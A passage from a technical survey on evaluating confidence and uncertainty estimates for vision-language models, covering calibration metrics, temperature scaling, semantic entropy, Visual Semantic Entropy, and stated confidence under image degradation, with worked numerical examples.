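With signal A, the user can only choose among tied answers at random, so the expected risk is 10 percent at every coverage. With signal B, the risk is 0 up to 90 percent coverage, then rises to 5/95, or 5.3 percent, at 95 percent coverage and to 10 percent when the user accepts everything.

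| Score | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Selective risk at 90 percent coverage | 10 percent expected | 0 |

Signal A is better for forecasting the total number of errors. For a clinic's next 1,000 answers, it gives the correct estimate of 100 errors, whereas signal B's average confidence of 0.78 implies 220. But if the clinic can have a specialist check one answer in ten, signal B is better. Checking the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence under signal B catches every error, while checking a tenth chosen using signal A catches about one error in ten.

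The two signals have similar Brier scores, but their errors are of different kinds. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting confidence, describes such a score as the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. Refinement error is the part that remains after correction because right and wrong answers share the same confidence. All of signal A's 0.09 is refinement error, so relabelling its confidence values cannot improve its score. Signal B's 0.072 is entirely calibration error, and changing 0.8 to 1 and 0.6 to 0 would bring its score to zero.

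A real model's stated confidence can behave much like signal A. In Du and colleagues' tests on medical images, one model's stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.49. Their correction method cut the calibration error to 0.26 but raised AUROC only to 0.55. The corrected confidence was closer to the model's accuracy but still nearly useless for identifying its mistakes.

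### Distance from the human distribution

None of these scores shows which alternatives a model considered. Signal B could rank every error perfectly without representing a single rival species. A tester who has human votes can compare the whole distributions instead, most often with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(human, model) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the human share for label i and qᵢ is the model's probability. The result is 0 when the two distributions match. It grows quickly when the model assigns little probability to a label that many people chose, and is infinite if the model assigns that label zero. Total variation distance, ½ · Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, is a less severe alternative that always lies between 0 and 1.

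Suppose people divide 0.6 to 0.4 between cat and dog. One model gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, for a divergence of 0.31 (with natural logarithms) and a total variation distance of 0.30. Another gives cat 0.6, frog 0.39 and dog 0.01. The second model's entropy is much closer to the human entropy, but it is uncertain about the wrong animal, and its divergence is 1.48 and its total variation distance 0.39. Entropy correlations like Singh and Pakrashi's would not penalise this mistake. Peterson and colleagues check for it more simply, by testing whether the model's second choice matches that of the human voters.

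Pavlovic and colleagues reject expected calibration error for images on which people disagree, because it uses only the probability of the top label. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, once with the original single labels and once with the distribution of human votes for each image. On digits that had divided people, training on the votes raised accuracy only from 73.9 to 76.6 percent but reduced the divergence from the human votes from 2.21 to 0.67, an improvement that expected calibration error would miss.

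A confidence threshold does not reliably remove the images that people find ambiguous. When Singh and Pakrashi kept only the images with an average model confidence above 0.95, the models agreed on almost all of them. The threshold removed some of the ambiguous images, but most of the human disagreement remained, as the mean entropy of the human labels fell from 0.247 to 0.156 on FER+ and from 0.075 to 0.057 on CIFAR-10H.

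### What temperature scaling can and cannot correct

Temperature scaling is a common repair for confidence that is too high or too low. It divides every label's score zⱼ by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. At T = 2, the four probabilities for the blurred warbler in the earlier example change from 0.46, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.35, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.15. The top label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The tester chooses T on held-out images with known labels, usually by minimising a loss that penalises low probability on the correct label.

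For a single confidence number, the same operation raises the odds, c/(1 − c), to the power 1/T. Using one temperature for all the answers never changes their order, so it can't make the score any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a signal gives every answer 0.99 and 90 percent of the answers are right. A temperature of about 2.09 turns odds of 99 to 1 into 9 to 1, or a confidence of 0.9. The calibration error falls from 0.09 to 0, but AUROC stays at 0.5. For signal B, T = 0.5 raises 0.8 to 0.94 and 0.6 to 0.69, which halves the calibration error from 0.24 to 0.12 and leaves AUROC at 1. No positive temperature can bring 0.6 below 0.5, so this method can't fully repair signal B, though a freer relabelling could.

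The order can change when the temperature acts on all the label scores and the tester then reads off the highest probability. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four labels:

| Image | Probabilities at T = 1 | Highest at T = 0.3 | Highest at T = 1 | Highest at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
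| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

Image B moves from second place to first when T falls to 0.3, because a low temperature magnifies the top label's lead over the second. Image B's top label has twice the probability of any other, while image A's second label is close to its first. At T = 3, image B drops to last place because its three weaker labels together take a large share of the probability. Temperature can't change the ranking when there are only two labels. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that it also doesn't affect a ranking by the highest raw score or by the gap between the top two raw scores.

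Researchers disagree about how much rescaling a network's scores matters in practice. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) warns that rescaling alone can make a confidence measure look better or worse on a risk-coverage curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that the effect is negligible, because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, because two images whose confidences cross at a single temperature are ranked in opposite orders above and below it. A tester who compares softmax confidences across models should therefore report the temperature or try several.

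A more flexible correction can do better than a single temperature if it is kept from overfitting. *CalArena* covers nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. On its vision tasks with more than two labels, a method that adjusts all the label scores jointly and penalises large adjustments beat its competitors in almost 95 percent of comparisons. Two other methods with about as many parameters but weaker or no penalties barely improved on temperature scaling, because they overfitted the small sets of images used to tune them. Berta and colleagues did not include language models, so this ranking may not apply to vision-language models.

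*Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (2024) reports that temperature scaling aimed at accuracy did not work for BEiT3, a model that answers questions about images, but that calibrating it towards the distribution of human answers was more effective.

### How small samples, bins and new conditions distort the scores

When a model makes few errors, a single one can change AUROC a lot. If signal B's value for one of the ten wrong answers rises from 0.6 to 0.95, that answer outranks every right answer and AUROC falls from 1 to 0.9, while the Brier score rises only from 0.072 to 0.077. If the test had two wrong answers instead of ten, the same change would lower AUROC to 0.5.

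The area under the risk-coverage curve is even more sensitive to the single confident error. Averaged over coverages from 1 to 100 percent in one-point steps, signal B's selective risk rises from about 0.006 to 0.057 when that error is included. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers instead of accepted answers. With this change, the average rises only from 0.0055 to 0.0145.

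A low error rate can also make the Brier score look too good. A signal that gives 0.99 to every answer, with 99 of 100 right, scores 0.0099. This is far better than signal B, even though the signal doesn't help find the one mistake. The Brier score is most useful for comparing signals on the same answers, because otherwise a difference in accuracy can hide a difference in how good the confidence values are.

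Coarse bins can hide miscalibration. If one bin covers everything from 0.5 to 1, signal B has an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.9, so its calibration error appears to be 0.12, half the real value. If its confidences were 0.92 and 0.72 instead of 0.80 and 0.60, the single bin would give an error of 0, while separate bins would give 0.144.

Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. For a perfectly calibrated signal near 0.9, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.02 in a bin of 100 answers. Splitting those answers into ten bins of ten raises the average gap to about 0.07. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes bins with equal numbers of answers as less biased than bins of equal width, but the tester still has to choose the number of bins. A useful report therefore includes calibration error for several bin counts, along with the Brier score, which needs no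 bins.

Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out the trade-off between hidden errors and noise when binning forecasts of a continuous quantity. In one example, 5,000 forecasts have errors that swing back and forth 50 times across the range. With too few bins, the swings average out, and with more than 303, noise pushes the combined risk of a false alarm and a miss above the chosen limit of 0.1. The permitted number of bins grows with the square of the number of forecasts. This formula does not carry over directly to a classifier's confidence in its top label, but the same trade-off applies.

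Calibration error can change between tasks even when the confidence signal does not. Erol measured token probabilities in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on two sets of 2,000 images. The model's confidence was about 0.999 on the question-answering set, where 55.6 percent of its answers were right, and every caption in the other set also fell in the top confidence bin. The calibration error was 0.443 for the questions and 0.087 for the captions. The error was lower for captions almost entirely because accuracy was higher, partly due to a generous marking rule that counted a caption as correct if it shared one content word with the reference. Averaged over both sets, this model had a lower calibration error (0.265) than a smaller model whose confidence did vary (0.329).

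New image conditions can have a similar effect. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that classifiers that were well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs were poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify.

Mixing clear and degraded images can inflate AUROC. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 clear images and 55 of 100 blurred ones correctly, and its signal gives 0.95 to every clear image and 0.55 to every blurred one. AUROC is 0.5 within each group but 0.77 over all 200 images. Detecting blur is useful, but the signal does not distinguish the blurred images that the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. A tester should therefore report AUROC separately for each level of degradation.

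A threshold based on a risk-coverage curve can fail even when the curve stays the same. If darkness lowers all of signal B's values by 0.15 and accuracy stays at 90 percent, the ranking and the curve do not change. But a user who accepts answers above 0.7, a threshold that worked perfectly in daylight, now accepts none.

Human distributions have the same weaknesses. If 80 percent of people would call a digit 4 and 20 percent would call it 9, six people labeling it will all choose 4 about 26 percent of the time, and the image will look clear. Grouping labels also hides disagreement, since votes split between two warbler species become unanimous once both count as "bird". Votes apply only to the image that people saw, so a tester who blurs the photographs has to collect new votes.

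## Confidence from output probabilities and repeated answers

The confidence signals that need the least computation are numbers a model already produces while answering. Others need more because the model must answer the same question several times, and those that need the most require answers about several altered copies of the image. Signals based on several answers correct some faults of those based on one, but all of them also respond to things other than uncertainty about the image.

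### Signals from a single answer

The simplest signal is the probability of the top label, which is 0.46 for the blurred warbler. To get a similar number from a vision-language model on a question with lettered options, the tester takes the probability of each letter as the first token and divides it by the total for all the option letters. If a model gives 0.3 to "A", 0.1 to "B" and 0.6 to all other tokens, "A" gets 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The rescaled number doesn't show that the model would probably not have written a letter at all.

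A free-form answer usually has several tokens. With tokens y₁ to y_T and with x for the image and question, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

The mean token probability is the average of the same factors. Suppose a model writes "golden", "-winged" and "warbler" with probabilities 0.5, 0.98 and 0.99. The product is 0.49 and the mean is 0.82. Nearly all the doubt is in the first token, since "golden" leaves few ways to continue. If the model writes a full sentence instead, adding seven tokens with probabilities of almost 1, the product stays at 0.49 but the mean rises to 0.95. Padding therefore makes the model look more confident when confidence is measured by the mean. Extra length can also make the product misleadingly low. An answer of 30 tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of only 0.21, even if all the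 doubt is about wording.

Using only the first token avoids both problems but can miss later mistakes. Zollicoffer and Vu (2025) argue in *Diverging Towards Hallucination* that some errors emerge only after several tokens. Their detector combines the scores behind the first ten tokens and had an AUROC 9.4 points higher than a detector that used only the first.

Entropy depends on the probability of every class, not just the highest. Singh and Pakrashi divided it by log K to measure disagreement among people; without that division, it is −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ. The warbler's four probabilities give an entropy of 1.23 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A classifier with probabilities of 0.46, 0.46, 0.04 and 0.04 has the same top probability but an entropy of 0.97, because two species hold most of the probability. For a written answer, testers usually compute the entropy of the next-token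 distribution at each position and average the results.

Token entropy carries some information about errors. *First Logit Boosting*, a 2026 study of models that mention objects missing from the picture, found an average entropy of 3.265 at nouns for missing objects and 1.948 at nouns for objects that were present. But it also found that starting a sentence with "The" lowered the entropy, although the word adds no visual evidence. Synonyms cause a similar problem, since a model equally likely to write "sofa" or "couch" has an entropy of 0.69 at that token even when it has no uncertainty about the object.

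### Semantic entropy over repeated answers

Semantic entropy removes the effect of synonyms by grouping answers before measuring their spread. The tester samples several answers to the same image and question, and a second language model judges whether each answer implies the other. Answers that imply each other go into one group. If wₖ is the share of answers in group k, then:

SE = −Σₖ wₖ log wₖ

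Suppose seven of a model's ten answers about a picture of a small bag are "pouch" and three are "bag". The semantic entropy is −0.7 · log 0.7 − 0.3 · log 0.3 = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats. If all ten answers are "pouch", the entropy is −1 · log 1 = 0.

The entropy of repeated answers can be zero even when the model gives some probability to another answer. A model that answers "pouch" 90 percent of the time and "bag" 10 percent of the time will produce ten "pouch" answers in a row 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The sampling temperature also affects the entropy. For one-token answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.988 and 0.012 and lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.07. Entropies from studies that used different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

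The grouping rule also handles coarse answers badly. "Warbler" implies "bird" but not the reverse, so a strict rule puts them in different groups. Seven "warbler" answers and three "bird" answers then have an entropy of 0.61, the same as in the pouch example, even though all ten can be true of one animal. Ten "bird" answers have an entropy of zero, regardless of how much the model supports each species.

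A model that repeats the same wrong answer also scores zero. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes two alternatives that use more than the group shares. Semantic energy uses the raw pre-softmax scores, so identical answers can still differ in uncertainty. CoCoA combines the model's confidence in its most likely answer with how much the sampled answers differ from it.

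Whether repeated answers are worth the extra computation depends on the task. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used photographs taken by blind people, with questions about them, to test how well each signal separated 150 low-quality photographs from 150 clean ones. For the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy over ten answers had an AUROC of 0.85, while the probability of a single answer had 0.84. Repeated answers helped more in *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well signals predicted wrong answers on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need both the image and everyday knowledge. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.702, while four signals based on token probabilities had between 0.596 and 0.625.

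A signal based on repeated answers may perform well for reasons that have little to do with the spread of those answers. On three of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, answer length alone separated poor photographs from clean ones better than semantic entropy did. For Gemma 4 12B, the AUROC was 0.87 for length and 0.77 for semantic entropy. That model refused to answer about 71 percent of the poor photographs and 3 percent of the clean ones, and its refusals differed in length from its ordinary answers. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best signal based on repeated answers reached only 0.67. Tests of these signals should therefore include answer length as a baseline.

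### Confident image tokens and confident mistakes

Huy and colleagues argue that semantic entropy misses some uncertainty because it relies on random sampling. If the image makes the model strongly favour "pouch", ten samples will all be "pouch", even when the right answer is "bag".

To test this, they needed a measure of how firmly the image was pushing, and they used the *logit lens*. A language model ends with an output layer that converts its last internal vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this layer to other internal vectors, such as those for image patches, and so expresses each patch as a distribution over words. For a patch with vector vᵢ and an output layer W:

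zᵢ = softmax(W vᵢ)

Huy and colleagues take the entropy of each patch's distribution in the model's final layer and average over patches:

H_vis = averageᵢ( −Σₖ zᵢ(k) log zᵢ(k) )

Suppose an image had only two patches. One assigns a probability of 0.9 to "pouch" and 0.1 to "bag", for an entropy of 0.33, and the other is split evenly over four words, for an entropy of 1.39. H_vis is the mean of the two, 0.86. A low value means the patch distributions are peaked. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that such a readout depends only on the image, because the question comes after the image and each token can draw only on the tokens before it.

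The images came from ViLP, a dataset in which the wording of the question suggests one answer and the picture supports another. Huy and colleagues kept the images for which Qwen2.5-VL gave a wrong answer, then compared the 20 percent with the lowest H_vis to the 20 percent with the highest. Since every answer was wrong, a good uncertainty signal should have been high in both groups. Semantic entropy was high only for the images with the least peaked tokens. When the tokens were peaked, the model tended to repeat its wrong answer.

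The researchers then added slight noise to the images and pooled the answers to the noisy copies. This raised semantic entropy for the images with peaked token probabilities. On ViLP, the average rise was 0.163 for Qwen2.5-VL (p = 0.02) and 0.094 for Gemma3 (p = 0.02). On *VLMs are biased*, a set whose pictures can lead a model to answer from memory, the rises were 0.075 for Qwen2.5-VL (p = 0.04) and 0.092 for Gemma3 (p = 0.11).

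These rises are modest. If the unit is nats, a rise of 0.163 is about what would result if half the images went from ten identical answers to nine identical answers and one different one, while the rest did not change. Noise reveals some instability in the confident mistakes, but the model still mostly repeats them.

Low entropy at an image patch also doesn't necessarily indicate confidence about what the patch shows. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens often turned image patches in late layers into commas, articles and prepositions. A distribution that assigns 0.95 probability to a comma has low entropy but doesn't identify anything in the picture. *LatentLens* (2026) found subwords, punctuation and unrelated Chinese tokens among the results. It also found that higher scores did not necessarily mean more interpretable descriptions. The details of the calculation also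 matter. The version of the lens in *TriLens* (2026) rescales each vector with the model's final normalisation layer before applying the output layer. The formula in Huy and colleagues' paper doesn't show this step, and omitting it could change the entropy as a change of temperature would.

Wang and colleagues tested the same average patch entropy, H_vis, as a signal of poor image quality. It separated poor photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 0.62 for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it also separated photographs with badly posed questions from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.70. The question comes after the image patches and can't affect their entropy, so this result must come from some other difference between the two sets of photographs. Few people had complained about image quality in either set, so H_vis seems to respond to image content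 as well as image quality.

### Rewording the question

In the earlier *VL-Uncertainty*, Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024) made five increasingly blurred copies of each image and paired them with five rewordings of the question. They sampled one answer to each pair, grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy. They then used this entropy to predict which of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers were wrong on MM-Vet, a set of 218 questions that call for several skills at once. The predictions were right 82.1 percent of the time with both blur and rewording, compared with 77.1 percent with blur alone, 74.3 percent with rewording alone and 72.5 percent with plain semantic entropy.

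Their rule predicts an error when the entropy is above 1. If the answers fall into only two groups, the entropy can't exceed this threshold, because its maximum is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit. The rule would therefore not predict an error even for a model whose answers were split evenly between "duck" and "rabbit".

Huy and colleagues objected that rewording measures sensitivity to the question, not doubt about the image. To test this, they built a grid that paired every rewording of a question with every noisy copy of the image. They then grouped the answers by meaning and checked whether each group came mostly from one wording or from one copy of the image. A group's text purity is the share of its answers that came from its most common wording, and its image purity is the share that came from its most common copy of the image. The purity for the whole grid is the average over groups, weighted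 by group size.

Suppose there are three wordings and three noisy copies of an image. The first two wordings always produce "pouch" and the third always produces "bag". The "pouch" group has six answers, three from each of two wordings and two from each copy. Its text purity is therefore 3/6 and its image purity is 2/6. The "bag" group has three answers, all from one wording and one from each copy, so its text purity is 1 and its image purity is 1/3. The weighted averages are 0.67 for text and 0.33 for the image, which correctly indicates that the answers depended on the wording.

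On ViLP, text purity was higher than image purity for all four models. The respective figures were 54.3 and 38.8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL, 54.1 and 43.4 percent for LLaVA-NeXT, 47.8 and 40.2 percent for InternVL3.5, and 37.4 and 34.6 percent for Gemma3. The comparison is fair only if the grid has equal numbers of wordings and image copies. If every answer is the same, text purity is one divided by the number of wordings, so a grid with fewer wordings than image copies would automatically favour text.

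The result also depends on the size of the two changes. Rewording may change almost every word of a question, while the noise barely alters how the picture looks. Huy and colleagues measured both changes with a separate model that embeds images and text together, and found that rewording moved the embedding by 0.056 on average and noise by only 0.012. The purity test therefore shows that rewording affects answers more than slight noise does, but heavier noise might reverse the order. The result is still a good reason to keep the wording fixed when measuring uncertainty about the image.

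Wang and colleagues' results are also evidence against combining changes to the image and the question. They compared Zhang and colleagues' method, which combines them, with semantic entropy computed from the same number of answers to the unaltered image and question. For poor photographs, Zhang and colleagues' method had the lower AUROC on both Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.61 versus 0.65) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.51 versus 0.59).

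### Visual Semantic Entropy

Huy and colleagues' own method, Visual Semantic Entropy, alters only the image. It has five steps:

1. Record the model's most likely answer to the original image. This is the answer whose reliability the score should predict.
2. Make ten copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 20.
3. Sample one answer to each copy at temperature 1, with the question unchanged.
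4. Group the answers by meaning and choose from each group the answer closest to the others as its prototype.
5. Compute the average distance in meaning between the prototypes of two groups drawn at random, each with a probability equal to its share of the answers.

The formula for the last step is:

U = Σ over k ≠ l of wₖ · wₗ · d(pₖ, pₗ)

Here pₖ is the prototype of group k and d is the distance in meaning. For seven "pouch" and three "bag" answers with an invented distance of 0.5, U is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21. If the three answers were "hat", at a distance of 0.9 from "pouch", U would be 0.38. Semantic entropy would be 0.61 in both cases. Despite its name, the new score therefore measures distance rather than entropy. This helps if serious disagreements should count for more, but it is a drawback when identifying a bird's species if the distance function treats two warbler species as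 nearly the same.

The method had the highest AUROC for predicting wrong answers on every benchmark. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL:

| Benchmark | Questions | Semantic entropy | Best rival | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 1,145 | 0.702 | 0.774 | 0.783 |
| OK-VQA | 5,046 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| MM-Vet | 218 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| ViLP | 900 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
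| VLMs are biased | 458 | 0.728 | 0.783 | 0.826 |

The gains are largest on the two sets designed to mislead models, but not for every model. On ViLP, Gemma3 scored 0.665 with the new method and 0.660 with ordinary semantic entropy. Some of the other margins are small enough to be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues compared sets of about 300 photographs, the uncertainty on each AUROC was plus or minus 0.04 to 0.07, and MM-Vet has fewer questions than that.

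Most of the improvement over semantic entropy comes from the noise. On A-OKVQA with Qwen2.5-VL, adding noise to semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761, and the distance-based score raised it further to 0.783. The paper reports conflicting results for SNNE, a rival method that uses the distances between individual answers. In one comparison, noise raised SNNE's AUROC from 0.700 to 0.720, but the main results list it at 0.744 without noise on the same test. If the second figure is right, noise made SNNE worse.

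### Ambiguity or fragility

The benchmark results establish that the score predicts errors better than the alternatives. Huy and colleagues also conclude that it captures visual ambiguity, but the results do not establish this, because an answer can be unstable for other reasons. A model that has learned a poor boundary between pouches and bags may change its answer about a clear picture when a little noise is added, and this fragility also predicts errors.

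ViLP tests whether a model follows the picture or the expectations the question sets up. A picture can contradict those expectations and still be clear, so ViLP can't settle the matter. The experiment with peaked image tokens also includes only images on which the model answered wrongly, so it can't show whether noise has the same effect on clear images on which the model answers correctly.

Scoring an uncertainty measure by how well it predicts errors can mislead. Huy and colleagues describe a case in which the model answered correctly about a highly ambiguous image, apparently by luck, and Visual Semantic Entropy was high. They count this as a failure because the answer was right, but it would be a success if the measure were judged on detecting ambiguity.

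Huy and colleagues offer one argument against fragility. They located the objects mentioned in the questions and answers and added noise only inside or only outside those regions. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside, 0.752 with noise outside and 0.783 with noise everywhere. They infer that the relevant parts of the image drive the score. However, the same score had an AUROC of 0.711 without any noise, so noise outside those regions still produced more than half of the gain from noise over the whole image (0.041 out of 0.072). Some of this may come from useful context around the objects, but a gain would also be expected if noise simply exposed unstable answers.

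A better test would vary ambiguity while holding accuracy fixed. The tester could collect images on which people agree and images on which they disagree, then choose a subset of each so that the model is equally accurate on both. The score should be higher for the images on which people disagree if it tracks ambiguity, and about the same for both groups if it tracks only fragility that leads to errors. The tester should also check that the model is split between the same alternatives as people are.

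Wang and colleagues ran a similar control for questions. They edited questions about computer-generated scenes so that several objects fitted the description, which guaranteed that the questions were ambiguous. The share of cases in which two models' uncertainty rose was 28 percentage points higher after these edits than after edits that kept the answer the same. Repeated answers can therefore reflect real ambiguity, at least when it comes from the question. A test for images could use scenes in which an obstacle hides the detail the question asks for.

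Sampling several answers to each noisy copy would also help, because Visual Semantic Entropy samples each copy only once and so can't distinguish between two cases. In the first, half the copies always produce "pouch" and the other half always produce "bag". The noise determines which answer the model gives, so the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69 but the entropy for each copy is zero. In the second, every copy produces an even mixture of the two answers, so the pooled entropy and the entropy for each copy are both 0.69. The model divides its support between the answers for a single image only in this second case.

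### How the size and type of alteration change the result

An alteration to the input must be large enough that the answers can change, but not so large that it destroys the evidence and creates the uncertainty it was meant to reveal. Huy and colleagues tried noise with standard deviations from 20 to 500 and got the highest AUROC at 20, with slightly lower values at higher levels. In *UniVRSE* (2025), a study of questions about medical images, mild cropping, rotation and colour changes raised AUROC from 74.4 to 76.3 percent, and making them stronger made little difference.

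Zhang and colleagues' results were much more sensitive to the range of blur. Their accuracy was 82.1 percent with blur radii from 0.6 to 1.4 pixels but 74.3 percent with radii from 0.6 to 1.0, a difference of 17 questions out of 218 for a barely visible change. They compared these settings on MM-Vet itself, so part of the best setting's lead may be due to chance.

Results also differ on which alteration works best. Zhang and colleagues got 82.1 percent with blur and 73.9 percent with noise. Huy and colleagues found noise better than blur for Qwen2.5-VL (0.783 against 0.749) and slightly worse for Gemma3 (0.778 against 0.782). Rotating and shifting the image or changing its colours was less effective than noise for both models. Hiding random patches was slightly better than noise (0.793 and 0.783), though they reported the best of several strengths for that method.

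As a baseline, Wang and colleagues made small edits that should not matter. They re-compressed images, trimmed 2.5 percent from each edge, changed brightness by 10 percent, and made minor changes to the questions. Uncertainty rose about as often after these edits as it did between two sets of answers to the same unedited input. After damaging changes such as heavy noise, it rose more often, by 11 to 20 percentage points. But the size of that rise poorly predicted which correct answers had become wrong, with a median AUROC of 0.60.

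The effect of altering an image also depends on the question. *VIHD* (2026) reports that hiding parts of a medical image rarely changed answers to general questions, such as the type of scan, but often changed answers to detailed ones. Similarly, noise may change the answer to "Which species is it?" but not to "Is this a bird?", so a tester should compare scores only between questions that require the same level of detail.

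VAUQ, a method that Wang and colleagues also tested, removes most of the evidence by hiding the parts of the image that the model attends to most, then measures how much the entropy of the model's answer rises. A large rise suggests that the answer depended on the image, so VAUQ treats it as evidence of confidence. Visual Semantic Entropy adds only slight noise, so it treats a greater spread of answers as evidence of doubt.

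## Confidence the model states, and its refusals to answer

Estimating uncertainty from repeated answers or altered images takes many runs of a model, and some companies don't give outsiders access to token probabilities. A tester can instead ask the model how sure it is. The reply is its stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence. Getting it takes only a few extra tokens, but it is text that the model has learned to write, so it can look reasonable without depending much on the image.

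### Asking for a number

Most prompts ask for an answer and an integer from 0 to 100, which the tester divides by 100. Some testers ask for the number in a second step. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and asks only for a number. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a separate probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. These probabilities don't have to add up to 100 percent, so they can distinguish cases that a single number can't. A model could give 80 to each of two warblers that both fit a blurred photograph, or 10 to every option if none fits.

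Some replies contain no number, and how testers handle them affects the result. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* drops replies such as "somewhat confident", which may selectively remove answers that the model hedged. Dang and colleagues fill in 50 for the missing number. If the other confidences lie between 80 and 100, this ranks every reply without a number last, whatever the reason for the omission. Testers should therefore report how many replies lacked a number and how often those answers were right.

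The wording of the prompt matters too. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tried three prompts on five photographs with Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. One prompt included a sample reply, "pizza" with a confidence of 85, and the model followed that format for all five photographs. With the other two prompts, it never gave both an answer and a number. In the full test, it stated a confidence of about 90 in almost every case. Ferdous accepts that the prompt may be partly responsible. A tester can check this by changing the 85 to 40 and seeing whether the stated confidences fall.

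### Why the number is learned behaviour

When a model labels an image "warbler" and states its confidence as "90", it produces the number the same way it produces the label, by scoring the possible tokens and picking one. Nothing in its design copies the probability of "warbler" into the number. The number can reflect uncertainty about the image only if training has created that connection.

The digits have probabilities of their own, which hold more information than the written number. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, read off the probability P(c) of each score c from 0 to 10 and compute an expected confidence:

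μ = Σ (c / 10) · P(c)

Suppose a model outputs its confidence as a number with one decimal place. For the digit after the decimal point, it assigns probability 0.9 to "9" and 0.1 to "8" when a photograph is sharp, and 0.55 to "9" and 0.45 to "5" when it is blurred. If the model always picks the most likely digit, it outputs 0.9 for both photographs, but the probability-weighted average confidence falls from 0.89 to 0.72.

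Training can also target the number directly. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, build on a method called RLCR, which rewards a model for each answer as follows, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Suppose the model is right on 70 percent of similar questions. Stating a confidence of 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, while stating 0.7 gives 0.21, the lowest possible. The best confidence to state is the true success rate p, which gives an average reward of p². A model therefore gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose and stating low confidence. But it can get much of this reward by learning how often it is right on each type of question, without using the details of a particular image.

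### Six ways to damage a food photograph

Ferdous compared stated confidence with the mean token probability of the answer in two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The test used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible dish names. Ferdous damaged every photograph in six ways (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution) at three severities. With the originals, this makes 19 conditions of 100 images for each model.

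Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even though its accuracy fell from 0.99 on the original photographs to 0.22 in severe low light, slightly worse than guessing among four options. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42 between the same two conditions. Its stated confidence could not be compared because it gave a number in only one of fifteen trial attempts.

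Ferdous concludes that token probability detects errors well when stated confidence does not. The strength of the evidence depends on how many errors each condition contains. Qwen2-VL made 143 errors in total, 78 of them in severe low light. These are some of its results:

| Condition | Errors in 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
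| Mild low light | 1 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Moderate loss of resolution | 5 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

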